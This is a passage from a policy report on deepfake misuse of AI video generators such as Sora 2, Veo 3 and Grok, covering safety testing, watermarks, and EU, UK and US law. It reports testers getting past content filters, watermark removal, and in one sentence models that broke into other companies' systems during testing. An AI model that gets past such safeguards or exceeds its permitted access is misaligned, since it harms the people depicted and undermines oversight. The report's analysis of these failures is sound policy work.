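Dan Kennedy, a journalism professor at Northeastern University, told TechNewsWorld that NewsGuard's results should surprise nobody, since Sora 2's purpose was to generate fake videos. He has a point, because a satirist or a teacher might have a good reason to make the same clips. NewsGuard measured what Sora 2 would make on request, which doesn't show how many people wanted to deceive others.

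#### Videos of the dead

OpenAI and King's estate announced the pause in a joint statement on 16 October, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). King's daughter Bernice had complained that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way, Gutierrez (2025) reported for Fortune. One fake showed King swearing during a famous speech, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025). People also made videos of the physicist Stephen Hawking.

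OpenAI said there were strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control, as quoted in Valinsky's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. Deepfakes After His Family Complained*. It also let the representatives of other public figures ask for the same treatment. This suggests that OpenAI had deliberately treated historical figures more leniently than living celebrities. If so, its filters may have been applying the rules correctly. They could have had perfect recall, catching every prohibited video, and still allowed the videos of King swearing that his family saw.

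Recall counts only the videos that a company has already decided to forbid, so a filter test can show that people are breaking a rule but not that the rule is wrong. Before launch, OpenAI could have learned that its rule was wrong by showing a few permitted videos to the families of the people in them. The opt-out came too late for that, and it depends on a family knowing about the videos and having someone to act on its behalf.

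The hateful videos may have had a similar cause. RMIT's newsletter reported that a civil rights group attributed them to the lack of an explicit ban on "targeted hate". OpenAI's 96.82% recall for extremism and hate would not account for racist videos that fell outside its definition of that category. Researchers also told the Guardian that they could generate videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, even though OpenAI's terms prohibited promoting violence. A video of a bomb scare can cause panic without showing the blood that a gore filter is meant to detect.

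#### Watermarks

OpenAI said at launch that every video would carry a visible watermark and signed metadata, and that its internal search tools could trace videos back to Sora "with high accuracy". NewsGuard tried one free online tool, which removed the visible watermark and left some blurring in its place. The test shows that people can remove the watermark, but not how often they do.

Three months later, NewsGuard asked chatbots about Sora videos without the watermark. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) reported that Grok failed to identify them as AI-made 95% of the time, ChatGPT 92.5% and Gemini 78%. OpenAI makes both Sora and ChatGPT, so its internal tracing tools evidently did little to help someone who asked ChatGPT about a suspicious clip.

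But the three viral pepper-spray videos still had their watermarks, and many viewers believed them anyway. OpenAI could have tested the watermark, found that it survived cropping and reposting, and still failed to predict this. It also needed to test whether people scrolling through a feed would notice the watermark and know what it meant.

### Google's video generators

Google launched Veo 3, its video generator before Gemini Omni, in May 2025. Time reported the weaknesses named in the title of its article, *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025). Al Jazeera's *Google's AI video tool amplifies fears of an increase in misinformation* described how its journalists easily made videos of missile strikes on Tehran and Tel Aviv, although Google said on its website that Veo 3 blocked harmful requests and results. The journalists did not measure how often Veo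 3 refused such requests.

The tests before release correctly predicted the kind of misuse that followed. Abrar, writing for the fact-checking site Dismislab, traced three fake videos about the conflict between Iran and Israel to Veo 3. In one, posted on 15 June, a man in military uniform begged Iran to stop its attacks. In August, Tariq (2025) found in *AI demonstration videos distort reality at a time of genuine global protests* that people were passing off AI clips of mass protests as real. The logo of Google's video generator was visible in the clips.

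Other misuse would have been harder to predict. Annie Lab's *False* (2025) reports that in mid-June, an eight-second clip of a television reporter watching a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole in Mexico City fooled viewers into thinking it was real news. Few testers would have thought to test for such a scene, and developers would have had no reason to filter it out. The clip carried both the Veo logo and Google's invisible watermark.

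The group Media Matters found numerous racist and antisemitic clips with Veo's watermark on TikTok, one with more than 14 million views, according to Particle.news' *Racist AI Clips From Google's Veo 3 Go Viral on TikTok Unchecked*. Hateful content is an obvious thing to test for, but Google could not have predicted from tests of the model alone how far a clip would spread on TikTok.

Google DeepMind published no safety figures for Gemini Omni that outsiders could compare with later misuse. There is also little outside evidence. In *Google's new anything-to-anything AI model is wild*, Johnson described making a deepfake of herself in front of the Eiffel Tower, but a reviewer making a video of herself is not an example of misuse.

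A NewsGuard test of Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro is more informative about where Omni might fail. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, reported that it produced images for all 30 false claims they tried. This does not show that it is worse than Sora 2, because the claims were different and some were about politicians, whom NewsGuard left out of the Sora test. But Google had this result more than five months before it released Omni and could have repeated the test with video.

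A fair comparison of generators would require giving each of them the same requests in the same week. A fixed public list of requests would make results comparable over time, but companies could tune their filters to it until a high score meant very little. NewsGuard avoids this by using claims that have just begun to spread, but that makes an October score hard to compare with a December one. A benchmark could include both a fixed set and a fresh one, and a growing gap between the two scores would suggest that companies were tuning their filters to the fixed set.

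### The test that is a crime to run

Testing is hardest for child sexual abuse material. British law covers any indecent image of a child that appears to be a photograph, whether or not a real child was involved, according to Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. A tester who got such a video past the filters could therefore be committing a crime. The British minister Lord Hanson wrote that developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail" or check whether their fixes work (Hanson, 2025, *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies*).

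Testers can instead score two classifiers separately on lawful stand-ins, one for recognising children and one for adult nudity. If a product allows sexual videos of adults, it can block one of a child only when both classifiers work. If each caught 98% of what it should, together they would catch between 96% and 98%, depending on how often they fail on the same video. But this assumes that the nudity classifier works as well on children as on adults, which testers are not allowed to check. A product that blocks all sexual content doesn't rely on the age classifier, but its nudity classifier's score still comes from adults.

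On 12 November 2025, the British government announced a change in the law that would let ministers authorise AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation to test models (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). A group of experts would design safeguards against leaks and protect the researchers' wellbeing. In the House of Lords two weeks later, supporters of the change argued that the existing law left testers open to prosecution (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025).

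The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026. Section 111, in force since 29 June, allows the Secretary of State to create defences for authorised testers through regulations, attach conditions, charge fees, and make breaches punishable with a fine. The defences can cover indecent images of children, extreme pornography and sexual images of adults made without consent.

A tester has a defence under section 111 only after the minister has made the regulations and authorised that tester, so a company cannot begin testing just because the section is in force. The section also permits testing but does not require it. Briefly's *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* quoted a demand that developers should have a duty to use the new provision.

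The rise in recorded illegal material makes this urgent. The Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated child abuse videos in 2025, an increase of 26,385%, according to the government's factsheet on the new law, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). That percentage implies only 13 videos the year before. In the first half of 2026, the foundation's analysts assessed 6,310 illegal AI images, more than in the whole of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Some of the increase in reports of such material may reflect better detection.

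These totals don't identify which generator made each file, so they can't show whether OpenAI's or Google's tests were accurate. The factsheet describes offenders adapting off-the-shelf models to make this material, which no test of Sora would predict. *'Dangerous' AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026) reports that the foundation's analysts also saw offenders praising tools that turn still images into video. Authorised testers would therefore do well to start with features that animate photos.

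### Learn from use, or wait for better tests?

OpenAI could have discovered most of these problems with Sora 2 without any real users. NewsGuard's test needed two analysts and 20 false claims, and one person with a free online tool could have tested the watermark. OpenAI may have run similar tests without publishing the results, but then it launched knowing about the weaknesses. Supporters of staged release could cite Sora 2 as proof that tests predict too little to justify a delay, but neither possibility shows that OpenAI needed to learn about these problems from use.

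Waiting would have helped less with the pothole clip, or with a harmless protest scene that someone later gave a false caption. A company cannot learn from more laboratory testing how many people will try to deceive others or how they will caption a video. It has to learn this from use, and it should do so with few users. Sora 2 was downloaded a million times in five days, and OpenAI already had a very large group of users by the time King's family complained.

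Bad test results also deserve more trust than good ones. If two analysts can get Sora to produce false news on their first attempt, members of the public can too, and someone more persistent may succeed even where the analysts fail. If tests predict misuse poorly, that is a good reason to doubt a pass but a weak excuse for ignoring a failure, so on balance it favours delaying release.

A company could improve its predictions by writing them down and comparing them with what happens after release. Suppose its tests lead it to expect 20 abusive clips in the first month from 10,000 users, and its reviewers find 60. It underestimated abuse by a factor of three. If it would otherwise have expected 200 abusive clips after admitting 100,000 users next, it should now expect 600. If its limit is 300, it should improve its filters before admitting them. The correction would hold only while the product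 and its users stayed much the same.

This approach is unacceptable for child sexual abuse material, because the company would be correcting its forecast by counting abused children. Until authorised testers can measure the safeguards directly, leaving out the riskiest features is safer. OpenAI did some of this with the first Sora by refusing to animate photos of children. A company can add sexual content for adults, or uploads showing people, after someone has lawfully tested whether its filters protect children.

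## Who should be able to require a safety case

OpenAI itself decided not to let the first Sora animate photos of children. xAI also decided for itself what Grok could do with photos of strangers, and reached a very different answer. Someone outside the company could have a say in such decisions, by checking the evidence or having the power to stop a launch.

### Three possible judges

The best argument for leaving the decision to the company is that it knows its model better than anyone and can switch off a feature within minutes, while a law can take years to change. Lawmakers would also have to guess how many abusive clips are tolerable. If courts make companies pay for the harm they cause, each company has a reason to find the cheapest safeguards that work.

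Liability's deterrent effect depends on victims being able to sue. If a video generator harms 1,000 people, one in ten of them finds out, and one in ten of those sues and wins, the company compensates only ten victims. Each award would have to be 100 times the victim's actual harm to give the company the full incentive to prevent such harm.

Outside evaluators can start work without waiting for a new law or for victims to come forward, and they can run tests that a product team hasn't thought of or would rather avoid. But a company normally chooses its evaluators, decides what they see and is free to ignore them. It can also choose not to commission any outside review.

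A legal requirement would apply to that company too. It would also help companies that want to be careful but fear losing users to a less careful rival, because every rival selling in the same market would have to meet the same standard.

Companies, outside evaluators and regulators can work together. An outside evaluator could check a video company's safety case, and then the company or a regulator like the one for North Sea oil platforms could decide whether to accept it. The main dispute is over who should have the power to reject a safety case.

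### Europe's rules for the largest models

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can include text-to-video models. In guidelines issued in July 2025, the European Commission suggested a rule of thumb that a model is general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ calculations to train it and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The developer of such a model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data.

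The EU AI Act's strict safety duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice on safety must send the Commission's AI Office a safety report before they launch such a model. Outsiders often can't tell whether a video generator is above this threshold, because companies rarely publish how much computing they used.

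Even if a model is over the threshold, its developer might tell the AI Office little about deepfakes. Signatories to the code always have to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A campaign of fake news videos might count as manipulation, but a sexual deepfake of someone's former partner doesn't fit any of the four.

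### The European ban on intimate imagery

The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 comes much closer to requiring a safety case for intimate imagery. It covers child sexual abuse material, as well as realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activity without that person's explicit consent.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the two ways a provider, the company that puts an AI system on the market, can break the ban. It can offer a system intended for making this material, or it can offer one that makes it as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An ordinary video generator would come under the second.

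The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the ban to the AI Act, explains what "adequate" means. Safeguards must match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of producing the material. The provider must allow for foreseeable misuse, including ways around the safeguards that need no significant technical modification, and correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

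This has several features of a safety case. The provider is responsible for showing that the safeguards on the specific system it is selling work against people trying to beat them. But the ban sets no numerical threshold, and the provider doesn't have to send its evidence to anyone before launch. It only has to defend its judgement if an authority asks.

It is unclear whether safeguards as good as Sora 2's, with 98.40% recall, would be enough. A trick that works every time is plainly reproducible, but it is unclear whether one success in about 60 random attempts also counts. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

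Tying the standard to the state of the art should help most against a company that lags behind its rivals. Reuters found that ChatGPT and Gemini refused requests that Grok carried out, and a regulator could use that kind of comparison. The standard helps less if every company's filters have the same weakness.

#### What the ban leaves out

The ban does not cover partly nude pictures that leave intimate parts covered and show no explicit activity, so it would not have applied to many of the bikini pictures that people made with Grok in January. The AI Act also prohibits only "deployers" from using a system to make the material, and that term excludes people acting for personal, non-professional reasons. If a man at home makes a sexual video of a colleague, criminal law would normally apply instead.

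The rules are harder to apply to open models. The preamble says that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example. MiniMax can't recall copies of H3, so it is unclear what the company would have to do about misuse. Regulators will also have to decide whether training an add-on to depict a new face is a "significant technical modification".

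#### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two, as Jarovsky notes, so a nudification app with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000.

On the ban's first day, the Commission sent requests for information under a different law, the Digital Services Act, The Brussels Times reported. It asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop nudification apps from spreading. The requests were about distribution, so they don't show whether the ban has changed any video generator's safeguards. National authorities and the AI Office will enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

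Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped design the ban, said he wanted to tackle the technology "instead of reprimanding platforms", according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The law professor Philipp Hacker expected the ban to make large companies think harder about protective measures. Both hopes are reasonable, but Entrevue noted that the ban would be hard to enforce against services outside the EU, and those services have the least reason to cooperate.

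### Labelling

EU law also requires providers to mark AI-generated video in a form that software can read. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, so the later deadline applied to Gemini Omni Flash, which launched in May. Since August, deployers have also had to tell people when they are looking at a deepfake, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*.

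Since September 2025, China has required visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated content. California's AI Transparency Act similarly requires large providers to embed hidden marks and offer the public a free detection tool.

Labelling is partly a duty before release, because a company has to build its marking system before launch. But a company could fully meet that duty while its product generated thousands of sexual deepfakes.

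### American law before and after harm

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers the most capable AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers of these models must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new one. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If people used a video generator to humiliate 10,000 women one at a time, the harm could fall outside that definition.

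The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate imagery of a person, including AI-made imagery, without their consent. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such imagery within 48 hours of a valid request. Both rules apply only after someone has made the video, and the removal rule does not help with copies that people share privately.

#### The Virginia and Oregon suits

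Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and two of SpaceX's AI subsidiaries, formerly named xAI, on 23 November 2026. They were the first states to sue over Grok's sexual images, according to *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Both states rely on consumer protection laws that predate AI video. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, told Reuters that state attorneys general had "stepped into the breach" because the federal government had not acted.

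Both states allege that the companies misled people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also makes a claim that matters more for release decisions. It argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an "unconscionable" trade practice, meaning roughly one so unfair that the law forbids it (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*).

A company can protect itself from a charge of misleading customers by promising less, for example by publishing a vaguer model card. That would not protect it from Oregon's further claim, because the state is objecting to the decision to offer the product. If Oregon wins on that claim, companies selling there would have good reason to write down before launch why they thought their safeguards were adequate. The result would be something like a safety case, though nobody outside the company would have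 to read it until a lawsuit began.

No court has ruled on the states' allegations. Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk's AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that X's safety team responded by calling sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", blaming users who broke its rules, and saying it had tightened Grok's protections during the year. SpaceX is suing at least two people it accuses of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material.

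Virginia alleges in its lawsuit that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the rules on Grok Imagine while xAI was behind its rivals, and that xAI's safety team had only two or three people before the launch, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026). The state also alleges that the January paywall raised X's mobile in-app revenue by 18% in one day. If the companies have to hand over internal records, those records could show much more clearly than any press report whether commercial pressure weakened Grok's safeguards.

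State investigators also tested Grok shortly before the filing. They found that it still turned ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images without asking about consent, and that when it blocked a request, it explained which words had triggered the filter.

The penalties may matter less than a court order to change the product. Oregon law allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, and Popular AI reports that the state wants the court to count each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. A hundred violations would cost at most $2.5 million, which is little compared with the $20 billion that xAI raised in January. An order to change the product could cost far more, but a judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough.

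#### How long it took

In August 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 15 other groups asked every state attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Grok Imagine over its "spicy" feature, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer advocates demand probe into xAI's Grok Imagine platform*. The surge of undressing images on X came more than four months later, and the first state suits came 15 months after the request.

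Others acted sooner, but still after the harm had occurred. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, began investigating X in January 2026. In March, the City of Baltimore (2026) sued under its own consumer law, alleging that the companies had hidden "defective design choices" from the public.

A consumer agency may also hear more from customers than from victims. *'I Want Everything Completely Uncensored'* (Novak, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission had 873 complaints mentioning Grok and released 153 of them to Gizmodo. Many were about cancelling subscriptions, and some people complained that Grok refused too many of their requests.

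### The gap between the rules

| Rule | Main duty | When it applies | Who checks the evidence before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for systemic-risk models | Report on severe risks | Before launch, for companies that signed | The AI Office receives the report |
| California's frontier AI law | Publish assessments of catastrophic risk | By launch | Nobody has to approve it |
| EU ban on intimate imagery | Have adequate safeguards | From the day the product enters the market | Nobody |
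| EU labelling duty | Mark AI-made output | With each video | Nobody |
| Take It Down Act | Remove reported imagery within 48 hours | After someone reports it | Nobody |
| Virginia and Oregon consumer laws | Don't mislead customers; in Oregon's view, don't offer an unsafe tool | In practice, after a state sues | Nobody |

The rules that require companies to produce safety reports cover disasters, and most rules on intimate imagery take effect after someone has made the image. The European ban partly closes this gap by making it unlawful to launch without adequate safeguards, even before anyone is victimized. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) had argued for this kind of rule on the grounds that national criminal laws varied widely and that the AI Act could hold the companies themselves accountable. But a regulator would usually learn that the safeguards were inadequate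 from the same complaints and news reports that reveal the harm.

### Calls for mandatory testing

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or third parties, Scripps News reported. He also called for stronger risk assessments that cover the models AI companies use internally. These proposals went further than an agreement with President Trump in which Anthropic and several other companies had promised to police themselves.

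Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, at what Amodei described as considerable cost. A company can therefore choose to wait without a legal requirement, but Amodei still wanted one, presumably because he can't make his competitors wait.

His proposals would probably do little about deepfakes. They respond to models that broke into other companies' systems during testing and to the prospect of AI that builds its own successors, and the report doesn't mention image or video generators. A testing law that selected models by computing power might cover a large video generator. But the testers would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or weapons, and it could pass every test while its filters let through sexual videos of real people. A law meant to prevent those videos would need to cover particular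 features, such as uploading a photo of a person, in models of any size.

### Delay, capture and skill

Delay is a real drawback when products change quickly. Runway added other companies' video generators, or new ways of running them, five times in eight weeks. If a regulator reviewed these changes one at a time and took 30 days for each, it would need five months to review two months of launches. Most of that work would be unnecessary, though, because the regulator could review each model once with its developer and then check only what a reseller had changed. A quicker draft mode needs less scrutiny than a tool that changes what someone in a video is saying.

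Large companies could also use the rules to keep smaller ones out. A safety case that cost €500,000 would take a quarter of the income of a company earning €2 million a year, but a negligible share of Google's. Large companies can also send the most staff to standards meetings, where they could press for methods that only they can afford. A law could limit this by letting small companies follow a cheaper alternative, such as a simple rule on photos of real people.

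Government approval also raises a free expression problem that doesn't arise with oil platforms. People use video generators for satire, journalism and art, and a government that could block a generator's release might use that power against tools its critics find useful. The EU concedes that its ban interferes with freedom of expression, and justifies the interference by limiting the ban to realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. A pre-release review with the same limits would be easier to defend than one that also covered false news, which would require officials to judge which videos were misleading.

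The hardest problem may be finding regulators who can tell a good safety case from a bad one like the Nimrod's. If a regulator approved a similarly bad safety case for a video generator, the company could use the approval in its defence when victims sued, leaving the victims worse off than if nobody had reviewed the safety case.

However, regulators don't need to match a company's engineers at everything. Virginia's investigators found serious failures in Grok with a test account, and regulators could run the same kind of test before launch with photos of consenting adults. They could pay specialists to try the more difficult attacks, and charge the companies for the work without letting them choose the specialists. But regulators can't estimate on their own how many people will attempt abuse or how often banned users return, because that information is in the companies' logs. A law requiring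 safety cases would also have to give regulators access to those logs.
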